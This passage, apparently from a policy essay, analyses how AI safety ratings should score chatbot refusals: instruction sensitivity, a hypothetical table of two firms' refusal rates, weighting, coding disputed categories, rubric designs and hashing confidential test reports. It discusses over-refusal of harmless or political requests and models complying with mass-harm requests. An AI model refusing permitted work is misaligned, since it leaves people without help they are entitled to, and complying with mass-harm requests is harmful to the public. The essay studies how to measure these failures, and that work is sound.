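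The researchers also changed the general instructions given to five of the models. The refusal rates of the three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon moved by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points, while those of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7. A rater who tests with only one set of instructions could therefore badly misjudge a model.

Other research supports measuring missed dangers and needless refusals separately. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for care robots and found no significant correlation between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones, so a rater can't infer one from the other. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds a category for partial refusals, which a yes-or-no count would miss. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*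 (2025) notes that most tests of needless refusal score each request on its own, so they can't detect when a model changes its answer to a rephrased request.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a rater tests two chatbots with 100 requests: 40 about politics, 40 about ordinary harms such as fraud or harassment, and 20 about mass harm.

| | Items | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
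| Refuses political requests | 40 | 95% (38) | 5% (2) |
| Refuses ordinary-harm requests | 40 | 90% (36) | 90% (36) |
| Refuses mass-harm requests | 20 | 40% (8) | 95% (19) |
| **Score if every refusal counts as safe** | 100 | **82** | **57** |
| **Score without the political items** | 60 | **73%** | **92%** |
| **Score if political refusals count as errors** | 100 | **46** | **93** |

If every refusal counts as safe, Firm A wins by 25 points, although its chatbot helps with most of the mass-harm requests. It scores 36 points higher than Firm B on the political items and 11 points lower on the mass-harm items. Without the political items, Firm B leads by 11 points. If political refusals count as errors, Firm A scores 36 points lower on those items as well, and Firm B's lead grows to 47.

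The models behave identically in all three calculations. The order changes because the rater has changed what counts as a good answer, and because the test has twice as many political items as mass-harm ones. Giving each item equal weight makes politics twice as important, though nobody chose that. The OECD warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and that a group with more items counts for more. In this example, 13 political items would have been enough to put Firm A ahead.

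Even with politics left out, Firm A's 73% looks respectable because its good results on ordinary harms make up for its bad ones on mass harm. The OECD calls this compensability, and it occurs in real ratings too. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index, Z.ai and Alibaba each got an F for risk assessment, a C- for current harms, and a D- overall.

A geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, makes it harder for a high score to offset a low one but doesn't prevent it. If ordinary harm and mass harm had equal weight, Firm A would score 65 with an arithmetic mean and 60 with a geometric one. A floor would work better. For example, the rater could fail any firm whose model refuses fewer than 90% of the mass-harm requests, however well it does elsewhere. In practice, the floor should be stricter and account for repeated attempts.

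### Sorting the mixed categories

The example assumes that everyone agrees which items are political. But headings such as "extremism" and "national security" cover very different kinds of requests, so a rater should sort items individually rather than by heading. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which requests all labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including operational planning and fictional role-play. The same sorting would help with the 314 risks in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024).

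| Heading | Mass harm | Ordinary harm | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | Planning a chemical attack for a terrorist group | Writing recruitment posts for the group | Explaining a banned religious movement's beliefs |
| "False information" | Faking orders to a nuclear plant's operators | Advertising a fake cancer cure | Asking whether an official death toll is accurate |
| National security | Attacking a national power grid | Finding a soldier's home address in order to threaten him | Criticising a government's defence policy |
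| Minors | Rarely any | Sexualising or grooming a child | Teaching a teenager about a protest that the state has censored |
| Self-harm | Rarely any | Encouraging suicide or giving methods | Discussing reports of suicides at a factory |

"Ordinary" refers to the number of people at risk, and some of these harms are as grave as any that one person can suffer. A rating limited to catastrophic risk would leave them out because they fall outside its scope. Some rules on minors don't fit any of the columns. For example, the Chinese standard requires services for children to let guardians limit usage time, which is consumer protection and has little to do with what the model says.

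Coders could sort each item by asking what would happen if the model fully complied. An item belongs in the first column if the answer could give real help to someone trying to cause mass harm, in the second if it could injure, defraud or endanger particular people, and in the third if the main objection is that it would embarrass or weaken a government. Coders could check their choice by changing the country in the request. A recipe for nerve gas is equally dangerous in Canada and China, but a coder who objects to a petition in only one of them is probably applying that country's speech rules.

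Some items will remain disputed, so at least two people should code each one independently, before they see any model's answers. One should know Chinese law well, and the other should come from a country with strong legal protection for speech. The rater should then publish both sets of labels with the coders' reasons. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that when groups rate the same harm differently, their disagreement is useful information about whose values a test favours.

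Automated judges would be a poor substitute. *RefusalBench* used three AI judges from companies in the United States, Canada and Israel. It had none from Asia because it excluded any judge whose maker also had a model in the test. The judges nearly always agreed on whether a model had refused, but legal cultures differ on the harder question of whether it should have.

Disputed labels can affect the grade. Suppose one coder moved ten of the 40 political items in the example to ordinary harm because they concerned "extremism". The score without political items would become 76% for Firm A and 79% for Firm B, and the gap between them would shrink from 18 points to 3. The separate mass-harm scores would stay at 40% and 95%. The rater should therefore calculate the score without political items under each coder's labels and publish both results.

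The procedure's two coders can't represent two legal cultures, and a coder who lives in China could get into trouble for publicly labelling a question about June 1989 as legitimate expression. Raters could offer coders anonymity or hire Chinese lawyers who live abroad, though those lawyers may see the law differently from colleagues in China.

### Three designs for the rubric

| Design | Firm A | Firm B | Main cost |
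|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Mass harm 40, ordinary harm 90, expression 5 | Mass harm 95, ordinary harm 90, expression 95 | More work and no single headline |
| One score that excludes political items | 73 | 92 | Strength on ordinary harms can hide weakness on mass harm |
| One score with a penalty for political refusals | 46 | 93 | Changes in political answers can hide weakness on mass harm |

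Separate scores give readers the most information. Someone worried about biological weapons can look at one score, and a newsroom choosing a chatbot can look at another. But the rater has to recruit experts in three fields and maintain three sets of tests. Journalists may also average the scores themselves, which would bring back the problem of how to weight them. The expression score in the example counts only refusals, so a real one would also have to measure propaganda.

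A single score with exclusions takes less work to produce and is easier to report. It suits a rating that covers only catastrophic risk, but the rater should then exclude ordinary harms too. The rater also has to state the exclusions clearly. Only 34% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they don't cover.

A single score with a penalty treats censorship as a harm, but it can mislead people about danger. If Firm A's chatbot began to answer every political question, its score would rise from 46 to 84, though it would still refuse only 40% of mass-harm requests. A Chinese firm couldn't lawfully make that change at home, while a firm elsewhere could offset weak safeguards with political openness. The size of the penalty would also be hard to defend, because no evidence can establish how many evasive answers about history are as bad as one useful answer about a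 pathogen.

Separate scores are the best choice for a rater with the resources to produce them, mainly because they keep disputes about politics from affecting the catastrophic-risk score. If readers insist on a single letter grade, the rater could base it on catastrophic risk alone and print the other scores beside it. For any design, the OECD recommends recalculating the results with different weights and with some indicators left out. If a firm's rank changes a lot, the rater should publish a range.

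### What a rater still could not see

None of these designs can reveal a test that a firm has shown only to its regulator. Outsiders can question a chatbot and examine published weights, but they can't see the company's threat model, the experts' questions or the rule for stopping a release. For example, the Future of Life Institute can't assess how much firms spend on protecting their model weights from theft, because firms rarely disclose it.

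How the rater treats missing evidence can matter as much as the rubric. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, a firm earns 30 of the 60 points for which there is evidence, and nothing is known about the other 40. Its true score could be anywhere from 30 to 70. Publishing 30 counts missing evidence as failure. Publishing 50%, its share of the known points, rewards firms for hiding their weakest areas. Reporting 30 points as "shown" and 40 as "unknown" would be more accurate.

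Firms can narrow the gap without publishing dangerous material. *RefusalBench* keeps its 15 openly harmful requests private, but publishes the criteria for choosing them, each model's results, and a hash of every request. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text is altered. On the day it released a model, a developer could publish the hash of a confidential test report, along with the date, the number of questions, and the testers' qualifications. An inspector who later saw the report could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

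A fingerprint doesn't show that the tests were any good, so someone independent would still have to read the report. Chinese firms may also need official permission to share what they have filed, and it isn't clear that they would get it. But they could let an outsider see their own weapons-related tests without handing over the filing, the keyword list or the political questions.
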